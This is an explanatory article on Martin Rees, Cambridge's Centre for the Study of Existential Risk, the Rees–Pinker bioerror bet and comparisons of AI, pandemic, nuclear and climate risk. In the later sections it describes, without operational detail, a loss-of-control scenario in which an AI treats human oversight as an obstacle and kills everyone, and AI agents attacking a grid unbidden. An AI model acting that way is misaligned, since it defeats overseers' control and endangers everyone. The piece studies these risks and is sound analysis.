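# Martin Rees and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk on AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change

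## Who is Martin Rees, and what does the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk study?

Martin Rees is a British cosmologist who served as Astronomer Royal, as president of the Royal Society from 2005 to 2010 and as master of Trinity College, Cambridge, from 2004 to 2012. In *Our Final Century* (2003) he warned that new technology had put civilisation in danger. In 2012 he helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. Its researchers study dangers that could end humanity or permanently destroy civilisation. They work on artificial intelligence (AI), pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and natural hazards such as volcanic eruptions. They do not all agree with Rees or with one another about which of these is the worst.

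### The argument of *Our Final Century*

Rees put a question mark in his book's title, but his British publisher removed it. The American publisher changed the title to *Our Final Hour* because, as Rees joked in the New Statesman (2014), "Americans seek instant gratification".

Rees wrote that many experts believed the world had been lucky to get through the Cold War, and that some put the cumulative risk of all-out war in those years as high as 50%. He expected the nuclear threat to last, because governments can dismantle nuclear weapons but cannot uninvent them, and a risk that looks modest in any one year adds up over decades. But he thought newer dangers would overshadow it. *A Scientist From The Early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds Of Surviving* (Yetman, 2026) quotes the book's warning that the downside of new technology "could be graver and more intractable than the threat of nuclear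 devastation".

His reason was that he expected biotechnology and computing to give small groups, and even individuals, destructive power comparable to that of the few leaders who could order a nuclear war in the twentieth century. Those leaders had to fear retaliation, but deterrence may not work on small groups or individuals. In *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, a summary of the book, Rees (2003) imagined "millions of independent fingers on the button of a doomsday machine". To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that a million people could each cause a disaster, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%, so a disaster within a few years is very likely even though nearly everyone is harmless.

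Rees gives malice and accidents equal weight in this argument, calling the two dangers "bioterror" and "bioerror". He warned that even a well-regulated laboratory could release a fast-spreading pathogen by mistake. He also told *Physics Today* for *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026) that "you can detect if someone is building a nuclear weapon", whereas one person in a laboratory can make a pathogen unseen.

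Rees wrote that a world in which millions of people held the power of a doomsday machine might be too unstable ever to arise, like a very tall house of cards. He thought it more likely that, perhaps within a decade, some individuals would be able to cause events on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks of the day. If such events recurred, and people knew nobody could prevent the next one, society might corrode.

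In the American edition of the book, the chapter on "terror and error", which contains much of the material on engineered viruses, is 20 pages long, as is the chapter on extreme risks, where Rees discusses physics experiments. Nuclear war gets 16 pages, human damage to the environment (including climate change) another 16, and asteroid impacts 10. AI has no chapter of its own, but Rees raises the prospect of superintelligent computers in a general opening chapter on technology.

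The number of pages Rees gave each danger is a poor guide to how much it worried him. He called the physics scenarios, in which a particle collider destroys the Earth or worse, exceedingly unlikely, but he wrote about them because they raise the question of who should decide whether to run an experiment with a tiny chance of utter disaster. In *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, a review of the book, Turney (2003) judged that pathogens alarmed Rees most, because engineered viruses were closer to reality than the other horrors. Rees had already bet $1,000 on a biological disaster, and the psychologist Steven Pinker later took the other side of the bet.

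Rees's warning about nanotechnology has held up less well. He considered "grey goo", a scenario in which tiny self-copying machines consume everything around them, and conceded that the odds were remote. In *End of the world?* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2003), the physicist Robert Park put the odds at zero. He pointed out that bacteria are already tiny machines that turn their surroundings into copies of themselves, and that they stop when the local food runs out. Park also argued more broadly that too much caution harms people, because science supplies defences as well as dangers. He wrote that if HIV had appeared a decade earlier, doctors could not have identified the infection until patients had full-blown AIDS.

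In the book's best-known sentence, Rees put the odds that "our present civilisation on Earth" would survive the century at "no better than fifty-fifty". This is an upper limit, and it applies to civilisation in its present form. He mentioned the danger to the species separately, as a longer-term risk "even to humanity itself".

Publishers blurred the distinction between the survival of civilisation and the survival of humanity from the start. The British edition carried the subtitle *The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival*, and the American publisher's description of *Our Final Hour* (2003) gave "humanity" a 50/50 chance. Yetman's headline of November 2026 repeats the error, although the article below it quotes the sentence correctly. The two claims are very different, since industrial civilisation could collapse and leave billions of people alive.

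Rees did not calculate the figure either. Turney called it "pretty much guesswork", given the nature of the dangers. The diplomat and environmentalist Crispin Tickell also had doubts, professing greater faith in human ingenuity, at least once people recognise a problem, in *A darker future for our pale blue dot* (Tickell, 2003). Neither reviewer offered a better number. The odds are best read as one well-informed scientist's statement of how worried he was.

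### Existential and global catastrophic risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of civilisation. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of worldwide disaster from which recovery may be possible. Researchers often define such a disaster as one that kills at least 10% of humanity, or roughly 800 million people today, though some use 25%, or roughly two billion. The Second World War killed about 3% of the people then living, so it would not meet either threshold.

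Even the people who built the Centre have defined existential risk differently. The philosopher Huw Price, one of its three founders, at first limited existential risks to those that are "our fault", meaning that they arise from human technologies, which excludes asteroids. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then the Centre's executive director, gave an asteroid impact as his first example when the journalist Richard Sergay interviewed him some years later. Ó hÉigeartaigh's definition covered anything that might wipe out humanity or "permanently and drastically reduce our potential for future flourishing". Price told Sergay that he would also count the loss of high-tech civilised life, a return to the dark ages, and he did not require the loss to be permanent.

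A nuclear war might destroy industrial society for three centuries before the survivors' descendants rebuilt it. Price could call the risk of that war existential, but it would probably not qualify under Ó hÉigeartaigh's definition. Nobody can know beforehand whether survivors would rebuild, so the label depends on a guess about the aftermath. Death thresholds avoid that guess, but they measure deaths rather than damage to society. A plague could kill a quarter of humanity and leave governments, farms and power grids working, while a disaster with fewer immediate deaths could wreck all of them.

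The choice of definition affects how the dangers compare. Price thought the risk of an engineered pandemic quite high, but he noted that many such pandemics might kill millions without threatening civilisation or the species. Still, he saw little use in strictly separating existential risks from "merely catastrophic" ones, because a sharp line would cut across his colleagues' research interests. He preferred that they treat the two together.

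### How worry about AI led to the Centre

The Centre grew out of a conversation about AI. Price (2013), in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, recalled sharing a taxi in Copenhagen in the summer of 2011 with Jaan Tallinn, a software engineer and co-founder of Skype. Tallinn told him he thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from heart disease or cancer, though Price added that Tallinn is not always so pessimistic. Price already knew the idea of an "intelligence explosion", put forward in the 1960s by the statistician I. J. Good, in which a sufficiently capable machine could improve itself, perhaps exponentially, and leave people far behind. But he had never met anyone in the software business who took it so seriously.

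Price was about to take up a chair at Cambridge, where he already knew Rees. He noted that Rees's work gave the most attention to biotechnology, and he saw himself as "a kind of catalyst between these two activists". Tallinn contributed the concern about AI, and Rees the concern about pathogens.

Price's own case for concern began with human intelligence, which he argued gives people control of their environment but is a product of biological accident and constraint. The brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on a limited supply of calories. Price thought technology was likely to escape those constraints, either by altering human minds or through machines that do what minds do, only faster and better. The machines would not need to be hostile to be dangerous. In the University of Cambridge's 2012 announcement of the project, Price said gorillas are dying out because people manage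 the animals' surroundings to suit themselves.

Price claimed no great expertise and had not seen a strong case for being as gloomy as Tallinn was in the taxi. But he also found no compelling grounds for confidence, and he thought that was reason enough to study the matter. His argument includes no probability or date, and it does not show that AI is more dangerous than anything else. Price also reported meeting a Cambridge zoologist who most feared designer bacteria and found the AI risk comparatively far-fetched.

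### The Centre's research, money and leadership

The Centre's 2012 announcement focused mainly on intelligent machines, but it also listed biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change. The founders gave natural hazards lower priority because, Price explained, scientists had studied them comparatively well and they were arguably minor compared with technological ones. Nuclear war was not a central concern either. Price told Sergay that it was a very serious risk, but that the founders had concentrated on new technologies because these seemed badly understudied and fast-changing.

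Research staff came later. The first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *About us* page, and the full-time team then grew to fourteen. A grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for five postdocs, whose subjects included scanning for future risks, decision theory for AI and responsible innovation. Other funders supported specialists in synthetic biology, environmental tipping points and AI policy. By early 2020 the Centre had four research areas:

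- global catastrophic biological risks
- extreme risks and the global environment
- risks from AI
- the management of extreme technological risks in general.

In its report that year, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2020) also announced a five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust, a Cambridge charity, and a second Templeton project, "A Science of Global Risk".

Some of Cambridge's work on AI takes place at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which the Centre launched as a spin-off in 2016 with £10 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. Price was its academic director until October 2021, according to its *Huw Price* page. The new centre's remit extends beyond the dangers of AI. Price compared AI with a self-driving car whose passengers want to get safely from A to B. With AI, he said, nobody yet knows where B is, and the new centre's researchers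 were to help work that out. Since 2023 both centres have belonged to the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity.

Some AI research stayed at the Centre after the spin-off. In 2018 members of the Centre and of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on security threats from AI. The University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, a case study for the 2021 national research assessment, credits the report with influencing OpenAI's decision in early 2019 to delay publishing some of its results.

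It is hard to establish how much of its effort the Centre devotes to each risk. Its 2020 report doesn't break down staff or publications by risk, but lists twelve papers and policy reports from the preceding four months, a small sample. Two are clearly about AI (publication norms, and the definition of "transformative AI"), one is about privacy and personalised targeting, and one is about fossil fuels. The other eight concern catastrophe in general, including how to estimate it, who governs it, why extinction would be wrong, and how the Roman Empire declined. None is specifically about pandemics or nuclear war, though the Centre held a workshop on advances in biological engineering in the same months. The Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023) counts 24 publications for 2022, also without a breakdown by risk, and highlights one on catastrophic climate change and one on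 huge volcanic eruptions.

The volcano paper shows how far the Centre had moved from risks that are "our fault". SJ Beard of the Centre and Rachel Bronson of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* describe a similar shift across the field in *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (2023). They write that many of the research centres began from the view that humanity needs transformative technologies and must learn to develop them safely. Researchers have since brought in ideas from disaster studies, security studies and the study of global systems.

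In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, recommended a $1 million grant, and its support allowed the Centre to fund a five-year director's post. The historian Matthew Connelly took up the post that July. S. M. Amadae, a political scientist from the University of Helsinki, succeeded him in March 2025. According to the University of Cambridge's *Sonja Amadae* page, she works on nuclear war, on climate change as a problem of collective action, and on how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks. Nuclear war had only a marginal place in the founders' plans.

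The Centre has also begun to teach, opening a one-year master's degree in global risk and resilience in 2025. Physics Today reported that the first class had about 30 students from 14 countries, with backgrounds ranging from mathematics to medicine. A PhD programme is due to take its first students in autumn 2027. In research, one member of staff has developed a bond index that large investors could use to avoid fossil fuels or AI. Others have joined role-playing exercises with military leaders to show them how easily their decisions can raise the risk of conflict. Amadae said it was "eye-opening" how readily the officers agreed to buy more types of weapons.

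## Why does Rees fear engineered pathogens more than an AI takeover, and what became of his bet?

Rees fears engineered pathogens more than an AI takeover mainly because one person could make a pathogen without anyone noticing, whereas he regards takeover as science fiction. He backed this fear with a public bet against the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker. Pinker won in January 2025 under a test they had agreed, which depended on what health agencies had declared about the origin of Covid-19. By then both men leaned towards the view that the virus had come from a laboratory, which would have made Rees right.

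### The terms of the bet

On Long Bets, a website where people stake money on forecasts, Rees predicted that one act of bioterror, or one laboratory error, would cause a million casualties in the space of six months, and that those six months would begin before the end of 2020. Pinker took the other side in 2017. The stake was $400, down from the $1,000 Rees had originally bet, and the winnings go to charity. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), an article the two men wrote together for the New Statesman, they explained that Rees had worded the bet to exclude natural pandemics. Pinker would not have accepted it otherwise.

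Under the bet's terms, which the musician and writer Bob Ostertag (2020) reproduced in *Better Long*, "casualties" should ideally include victims who needed hospital treatment as well as deaths, but not deaths that the pathogen caused only indirectly. The figure would be the highest given by the World Health Organization (WHO), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or a third health body.

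Rees's bet does not show that he thought the disaster more likely than not. Long Bets requires both sides to stake the same amount, as the essayist Gwern explains in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, so every bet is at even odds. Someone hoping to make money would therefore take Rees's side only if he thought the chance was above half. But Rees stood to gain nothing personally and "fervently hoped to lose", and a much smaller chance of a million casualties would still be alarming.

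### Pinker's arguments and Rees's replies

Pinker argued on the Long Bets site that people overestimate the risk of disaster. A scenario that is easy to imagine seems probable, and gloom helps a forecaster's reputation, because "pessimists are seen as serious and responsible, optimists as complacent and naive". He listed failed doomsday predictions, including nuclear war between the superpowers and the Y2K bug. Rees answered that good news can also mislead. In finance, a sudden loss can wipe out years of gradual gains, and he thought the same was true of biotechnology and pandemics.

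Pinker's point about reputations is a reason to distrust pessimists in general, but it doesn't show that a particular warning is wrong. His list of failures has a similar weakness, because the world may have been lucky that the Cold War ended without a nuclear war.

His argument from the historical record was stronger. If an extreme and specific kind of event has never happened, he argued, the odds are against it. The successful bioterror attacks he could cite fell far short of a million casualties. The Rajneeshee cult made 751 people ill and killed nobody, and the American anthrax letters killed five people. An accidental leak of anthrax from a Soviet weapons programme killed 66.

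Rees replied that rare, extreme events account for most of the total risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that small attacks kill 50 people every year, and that there is also a 1% chance each year of a catastrophe that kills ten million. The catastrophe adds an average of 100,000 deaths a year, 2,000 times as many as the small attacks. Yet there is about a 90% chance that a decade will pass without one, and someone looking only at that decade's records would think biological attacks a minor problem. Pinker partly agreed, saying that catastrophic pandemics are unlikely but "not astronomically unlikely". The two men disagreed about how unlikely they are, and about how reliable a guide the past is when the technology is changing.

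The joint article gives several examples of that change. In 2011 research groups in the Netherlands and the United States showed that it was surprisingly easy to make the H5N1 influenza virus both more virulent and more transmissible. Supporters said the work would help scientists prepare vaccines before a similar strain arose naturally. Critics thought the danger of an escape or theft outweighed that benefit. The US government stopped funding such "gain-of-function" experiments in 2014 and relaxed the ban in 2017. In 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had synthesised horsepox, an extinct virus, which implied that someone could also construct smallpox.

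Pinker also doubted that many people would want to use such knowledge to kill at random, arguing that if they did, every city would have daily bombings. He added that fewer still would have the "knowledge, skill, intelligence and discipline" to engineer a pathogen, and that complex plots tend to fail through mishaps, incompetence, defection or surveillance. Rees replied that "even one feat is too many if its damage cascades globally".

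The risk depends heavily on how many people are capable of causing a disaster. If a thousand people had the skill, instead of the million in the earlier example, the chance of a disaster in a given year would fall from about 63% to about 0.1%. When Rees made his prediction, he expected "thousands—even millions" of people to have the capability by 2020, a range that includes both cases.

Pinker's doubts about motives and plots apply only to bioterror, since an accident needs no malice and can happen in a competent, well-funded laboratory. The deadliest event on his list was an accident. The joint article cites another, Britain's 2007 foot-and-mouth outbreak, which began with a leak from the Pirbright laboratory in Surrey. Bioerror was therefore the stronger half of Rees's prediction, and the bet came to depend on it.

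### Covid-19 and the settlement of the bet

Covid-19 easily passed the threshold. The science writer Matt Ridley, who thinks the virus probably leaked from a laboratory, counts at least half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by December. The deaths in those last six months would have been enough, without counting anyone in hospital. The bet therefore depended on whether the virus had come from a laboratory, in which case Rees would win, or had passed naturally from animals to people, in which case Pinker would.

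When the bet fell due in the first week of January 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin for Covid-19. Pinker and Rees agreed at once to wait for better evidence, because they could not rule out a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, in the city where the first human cases appeared. Pinker thus gave up an immediate win over Rees, who had hoped to lose. By June 2021 the laboratory theory had gained support, but they warned that Chinese secrecy might prevent them from ever settling the bet.

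In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed on a substitute test. Rees would win if at least two of eleven named public health agencies stated by the end of 2024 that Covid-19 had more likely than not begun in a laboratory. Pinker (2024), in *Betting men*, a letter to the *Spectator*, explained that they took the question from the forecasting website Metaculus because their own bet lacked a criterion and a deadline. Metaculus (2020) resolved the question as "No" in January 2025, so Pinker won.

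Pinker could win the bet simply because the agencies kept quiet. Ridley went through the list before the deadline and found that the CDC and the European, Canadian, Korean, Japanese, Singaporean, Hong Kong and German agencies had taken no position. He thought politics ruled out a statement from the Chinese agency or the WHO, and Public Health England no longer existed. Rees and Pinker needed some way to end the bet, but, as Pinker conceded in his letter, this one depended on what officials were willing to declare rather than on where the virus came from.

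Intelligence agencies were not on the list, so their findings could not help Rees, and they disagreed in any case. By early 2023, according to GZERO Media's *Lessons from the COVID lab-leak fiasco*, the FBI favoured a laboratory leak with moderate confidence and the US Department of Energy with low confidence. Four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured a natural origin, also with low confidence. In December 2024 a panel of the US House of Representatives sided with the laboratory theory after 25 meetings and more than 30 interviews, though Fortune (2024) noted that governments and scientists had not reached a consensus.

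In January 2025 the CIA began to favour a laboratory origin for Covid-19, with low confidence. It said that both origins remained plausible, and Fortune (2025) reported that the agency had reanalysed existing intelligence and had no new evidence. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), a partisan outlet that rejects the laboratory theory, reported that the White House had since replaced a public health website with one that calls a laboratory leak the "true origin" of Covid-19.

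In June 2025, the WHO's scientific advisory group instead favoured an animal origin. In a *Nature* article, which appears as the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID’s origins*, 23 of the group's 27 original members wrote that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports this explanation. The group did not consider the question settled. Holmes, Rambaut and colleagues (2025), virologists who themselves favour an animal origin, acknowledge this in *COVID conspiracy theories are making it harder to prevent the next pandemic*.

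The advisory group's judgement deserves more weight than politicians' declarations because it rests on published research that other scientists can check. But a laboratory accident might leave little trace in published research, especially without China's cooperation. Late in 2024 Rees told Ridley that the odds had "tilted in favour of the lab-origin", and Pinker put the probability of a leak at 0.6, though neither Rees nor Pinker is a virologist. Rees also told Ridley that he hoped nobody would ever find out what happened in Wuhan, because identifying a villain would worsen relations between the United States and China.

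### What the origin of Covid-19 would show about future risk

If Covid-19 came from a laboratory, bioerror has already killed millions of people, and Pinker can no longer argue that nothing of the kind has ever happened. UnHerd went further in 2021, arguing that proof of a leak would make it wiser to listen to people like Rees than to Pinker. One accident is not enough to support that conclusion, because it would not refute Pinker's data on the long decline of violence and disease.

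A leak would not confirm everything in Rees's warning either. The Wuhan Institute of Virology is an established research institute, so an accident there would not show what a lone individual can do. The pathogen also might not have been engineered. Rees and Pinker agreed that any laboratory origin would count as a win for Rees, so he could win even if the laboratory's staff had collected the virus from an animal and never altered it.

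If the virus came from an animal, laboratories could still be very dangerous. The bet ran for only about four years after Pinker accepted it. Even if the chance of a disastrous release were as high as 5% a year, there would be an 81% chance of four years without one. Pinker was therefore likely to win whether or not Rees was right to worry.

Neither origin of Covid-19 would show that pathogens threaten the survival of civilisation. The pandemic killed far fewer people than the usual definitions of a global catastrophe require, and societies kept functioning. Scientists developed vaccines within a year, which Rees and Pinker both count among the greatest achievements of science. But they point out that there was still no AIDS vaccine after 40 years, so a quick defence against the next pathogen is far from certain.

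### Why Rees puts AI takeover lower

Rees compares dangers largely by how hard they are to police, which is why he contrasts pathogens with nuclear weapons. Biotechnology needs only small-scale equipment that also has peaceful uses, and some people practise it as a hobby. Hundreds of laboratories study or modify dangerous pathogens. Rees expects governments to enforce rules on this work worldwide no more successfully than they have enforced drug and tax laws.

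Governments, and terrorist groups with specific aims, have reason to avoid biological weapons because nobody can predict how far a pathogen will spread. Rees and Pinker describe "the real nightmare" as a deranged loner with expertise in biotechnology who thinks there are too many people on the planet and does not care who becomes infected.

Rees applied similar reasoning to computer networks in *AI Regulation Bill* (Rees, 2026), a speech to a House of Lords committee on 4 June 2026. He said he worried less about "the science fiction scenarios of a takeover by superintelligence" than about the breakdown or sabotage of electricity grids, satellite navigation and the internet. Because these networks depend on one another, he thought a failure could cause a societal breakdown that "cascades globally". He thought regulators would struggle to control both cybercriminals and the makers of "rogue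 viruses", since neither needs the large facilities that a nuclear programme does.

In the speech, Rees put network failure above AI takeover, but he did not say whether he feared network failure more than an engineered pathogen, and he gave no probabilities. He did not rule out takeover either. Experts such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind today's AI, have talked of human extinction, and Rees said only that this "may be an exaggeration".

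How easily governments can police a danger is also an incomplete guide to its size, because it affects whether anyone can prevent a disaster but not how many people the disaster would kill. AI could look either easier or harder to control than biology. Developers train the most capable systems in large data centres, which are at least as conspicuous as a nuclear plant, but people can copy a finished system to computers elsewhere. Rees did not discuss this in his speech.

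Rees's worries about AI have shifted. AI was a side issue in *Our Final Century*. Fifteen years later, in the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* (Rees, 2018), he spoke mostly about its effects on everyday life. He worried that patients and prisoners might face decisions nobody could explain to them, that facial recognition would erode privacy, and that white-collar workers would lose their jobs. On security, he cited the report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which warned that AI would put cyberattacks within reach of more people. He expected the contest between criminals and defenders to become "still more expensive and vexatious", a much milder prospect than the global breakdown he described in 2026.

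In 2018, Rees also gave a reason for doubting that machines would soon rival people. Computers learned from millions of examples, he said, but to understand human behaviour they would have to observe people in homes and workplaces, where events unfold very slowly by a computer's standards. He thought they might never overcome this barrier, but if they did, their much faster "thoughts" could give them advantages over humans. Language models have since learned a great deal about people from text, which weakens this reason for doubt. However, a machine that understands people does not necessarily have the means or the tendency to seize power.

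### How his view fares against the evidence of late 2026

Events in the months after the June speech offer a rough test of Rees's view, though not one he proposed. *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* (Lee, 2026) reports that hackers are making more use of AI. It automates steps of an attack, and AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, can mount coordinated attacks on targets around the world. This supports Rees's claim that a few people could sabotage networks on which many depend. It is weaker evidence for a global breakdown, which would also require failures to spread between networks faster than engineers could repair them.

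The same attacks make it harder to separate sabotage from loss of control. A criminal who directs a group of AI agents against a power grid fits Rees's description exactly. If the agents attacked a grid that nobody had told them to attack, human control would have failed, which would support the fears he plays down. It would still fall well short of a takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting power over people.

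Alarm about AI has grown among scientists. On 16 September 2026, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society wrote to its president expressing "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI", according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026). They referred to the implications for "humanity and civilisation", which could cover both a takeover and the kind of breakdown Rees fears.

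In biology, AI may be weakening Pinker's argument that few people have the necessary skill. Scientists have shown that AI can help produce novel viruses, and Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, calls for several layers of defence before anyone demonstrates an effective AI-enabled weapon. Ken McCallum, head of the British security service MI5, warned in October that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. But EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* reports that models tested by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish, even though they had become better at answering biology questions. Lee likewise reports that turning knowledge into a working weapon still takes expert skill.

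Some of the protection Pinker counted on remains for now. But if AI raised the number of people capable of causing a disaster from a thousand to ten thousand, and each still had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, the yearly risk would rise from about 0.1% to about 1%, even if no machine escaped human control.

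## Do the Centre's researchers rank AI above pandemics, nuclear war and climate change?

The closest thing to a ranking by the Centre is a list of ten threats to civilisation that WIRED UK printed in early 2017, with priorities the magazine attributed to the Centre's team. AI takeover and pandemics both had "very high" priority, while nuclear war and extreme climate change had "low to medium". Jaan Tallinn, the co-founder most worried about AI, argued that AI also raises the other risks, for example if it helped someone design a virus.

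The list is weak evidence of what the Centre's researchers thought, because it is unclear whose judgement it reflects. CSER's *Wired UK article* (2017), a notice on the Centre's website, names three other organisations that the magazine featured: Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) and the Leverhulme Centre. According to de Neufville, in *Wired UK*, a note on GCRI's site, the article on the ten threats discussed GCRI's research on accidental nuclear war and on climate change, two of the dangers with the lower priority.

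A risk's priority can depend on how much work other people are already doing on it, as well as on its probability. That is partly why the Centre's founders had put new technologies ahead of nuclear war.

### Which of the four dangers could kill everyone?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Centre's former executive director, has since compared the dangers in much more detail. He now works at the Leverhulme Centre and speaks for himself. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) asked "what could kill everyone, and how likely is it to happen?" Few disasters could cause extinction, because one would have to kill nearly all the people in every environment where humans live and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

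Climate change would kill mainly through drought, heat, famine and disease. How bad it gets depends partly on how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change now gives a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, which makes the most extreme outcomes less probable than they once seemed, but scientists have not ruled them out. In one model, carbon dioxide at roughly three times today's level broke up low-lying clouds and added another 8°C of warming, though the modellers stressed how uncertain this was. Some scholars consider the direct risk of extinction very low. Ó hÉigeartaigh left the question open, while Luke Kemp and colleagues call the worst cases "dangerously unexplored" in their paper "Climate Endgame".

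He was more definite about natural pandemics, and knew of no credible research describing how one could wipe out humanity. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. Epidemics that arrived with European colonists killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas, but even there some people survived.

Engineered organisms could be more dangerous than anything in nature. Ó hÉigeartaigh described a "stealth" scenario in which an infection with a long incubation period reaches most of humanity before anyone falls ill. He also cited the biologists who in 2024 called for a halt to work towards "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all existing life. They thought these bacteria would probably evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Published estimates of the risk of extinction from engineered organisms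 range from "extremely low" to 1 in 30 this century. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought no robust figure was possible, and that a pathogen was more likely to wipe out humanity in combination with other disasters than alone.

Nuclear war has the most detailed death estimates of the four. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. One modelling team estimated in 2022 that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. Another team had predicted in 2019 that much less soot would reach the upper atmosphere, so scientists still dispute the scale of the famine. Ó hÉigeartaigh judged nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly, although it would leave the survivors less able to deal with other threats.

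For AI he described three routes to catastrophe:

- People could use AI to wage more destructive wars, or it could help a military crisis to escalate.
- AI could speed up other sciences, such as biology, faster than people learn to understand and govern the results.
- People could lose control of an AI system that plans better than they do. Such a system might treat human oversight as an obstacle and alter the environment on a huge scale, killing everyone because it was indifferent to their survival.

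Ó hÉigeartaigh called loss of control the AI scenario "most directly linked to human extinction", but he gave no probability and noted that many leading researchers consider it highly unlikely. As support, he cited reasoning about how such a system might behave and the opinions of people who work on AI. Nobody has evidence on loss of control equivalent to the crop models for nuclear winter or the death records for influenza.

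He also did not rank AI first, writing instead that technologies nobody has yet developed "plausibly represent the greatest direct risk of human extinction". His review supports the narrower conclusion that loss of control of AI is a more direct route to extinction than nuclear war or a natural pandemic.

### How the order depends on the outcome

The modelled war between the United States and Russia kills over 60% of the world's population, far above the 25% threshold for a global catastrophe. But about three billion people survive, so the war would not count in a ranking of extinction risks.

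Some invented figures show how this can reverse the order. Suppose there is a 5% chance this century of a nuclear war that kills five billion people, and that one such war in a thousand leads to extinction. Suppose also that AI has a 2% chance of killing all eight billion people and otherwise does no harm. Nuclear war is then more likely to cause a global catastrophe (5% against 2%) and has a higher expected death toll (250 million against 160 million). But AI is 400 times as likely to cause extinction (1 in 50 against 1 in 20,000).

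Two researchers could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about which danger comes first. In this example, someone who cares mainly about people alive today would put nuclear war first. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than any other disaster, because it also prevents future generations from existing, would put AI first.

### Toby Ord's estimates

The best-known figures come from outside the Centre. They are the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's best guesses at the chance of an existential catastrophe within 100 years. He published them in *The Precipice* (2020) and restated those for the four main dangers in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*.

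| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI whose goals conflict with human ones ("unaligned" AI) | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Large volcanic eruptions | 1 in 10,000 |
| All causes, including others not listed | 1 in 6 |

Ord thus rates the risk from AI as three times that from engineered pandemics and 100 times that from nuclear war, whereas Rees fears pathogens more than an AI takeover. Ord's figure for nuclear war is the chance of an existential catastrophe, not of war itself. He kept it low because he knew of no scientific account of how a war fought with existing weapons could cause extinction, and no solid account of how such a war could end civilisation for good.

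Ord's 1 in 10 figure for AI is also limited to unaligned AI. When he discussed pandemics in the talk, he included the danger that language models would help people make pathogens. On Tallinn's argument, some of the pandemic risk is also a reason to worry about AI, which would widen the gap between AI and the other risks.

By 2024 Ord thought the risk from climate change had fallen, because emissions were well below the worst projections and very high warming looked less likely. He thought nuclear risk had risen, because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last major arms treaty between the United States and Russia was due to expire in 2026, and a foundation that supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace had withdrawn.

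He called the changes in AI mixed. Governments were paying more attention, but large companies were racing each other. He noted that language models had absorbed a great deal about human values and were not inherently agents pursuing goals. But he expected people to build agents out of them, and companies have since done so, which makes the models' lack of inherent goals less reassuring. He gave no new numbers because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and no risk had shifted enough to change its rounded figure.

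Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it reasonable to regard Ord's figures as partly guesswork. He also cited critics who find the estimates for climate change and engineered pandemics too high. If they are right, the risk from AI exceeds those two risks by more than Ord thought. Ord's total of 1 in 6 is close to the 19% chance of extinction by 2100 that risk experts gave in a 2008 survey. This agreement is only modest support, since both numbers are opinions from a small field whose members read one another's work.

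Carla Zoe Cremer and Kemp, who has worked at the Centre, object to the values behind such comparisons. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) places *The Precipice* in a "techno-utopian" tradition that measures a catastrophe by how much future value it destroys. They point out that under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's original definition, even a billion years of fair and sustainable life would count as an existential catastrophe if technology stopped advancing, and they doubt that most people would accept this. They also criticise "simplistic, threat-based models" of risk. Their argument about values affects how much worse extinction is than a war that kills five billion people, but it gives no reason to think that 1 in 10 is the wrong probability for AI.

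### Is the risk from volcanoes 1 in 6 or 1 in 10,000?

The volcano researchers Mike Cassidy and Lara Mani, a member of the Centre's staff, also challenged Ord. Their paper *Huge volcanic eruptions* (2022) called for better preparation, and the University of Cambridge publicised their figure of a one-in-six chance of a magnitude 7 eruption within 100 years. That is more than 1,600 times Ord's estimate for volcanoes and, by coincidence, the same as his total for all causes.

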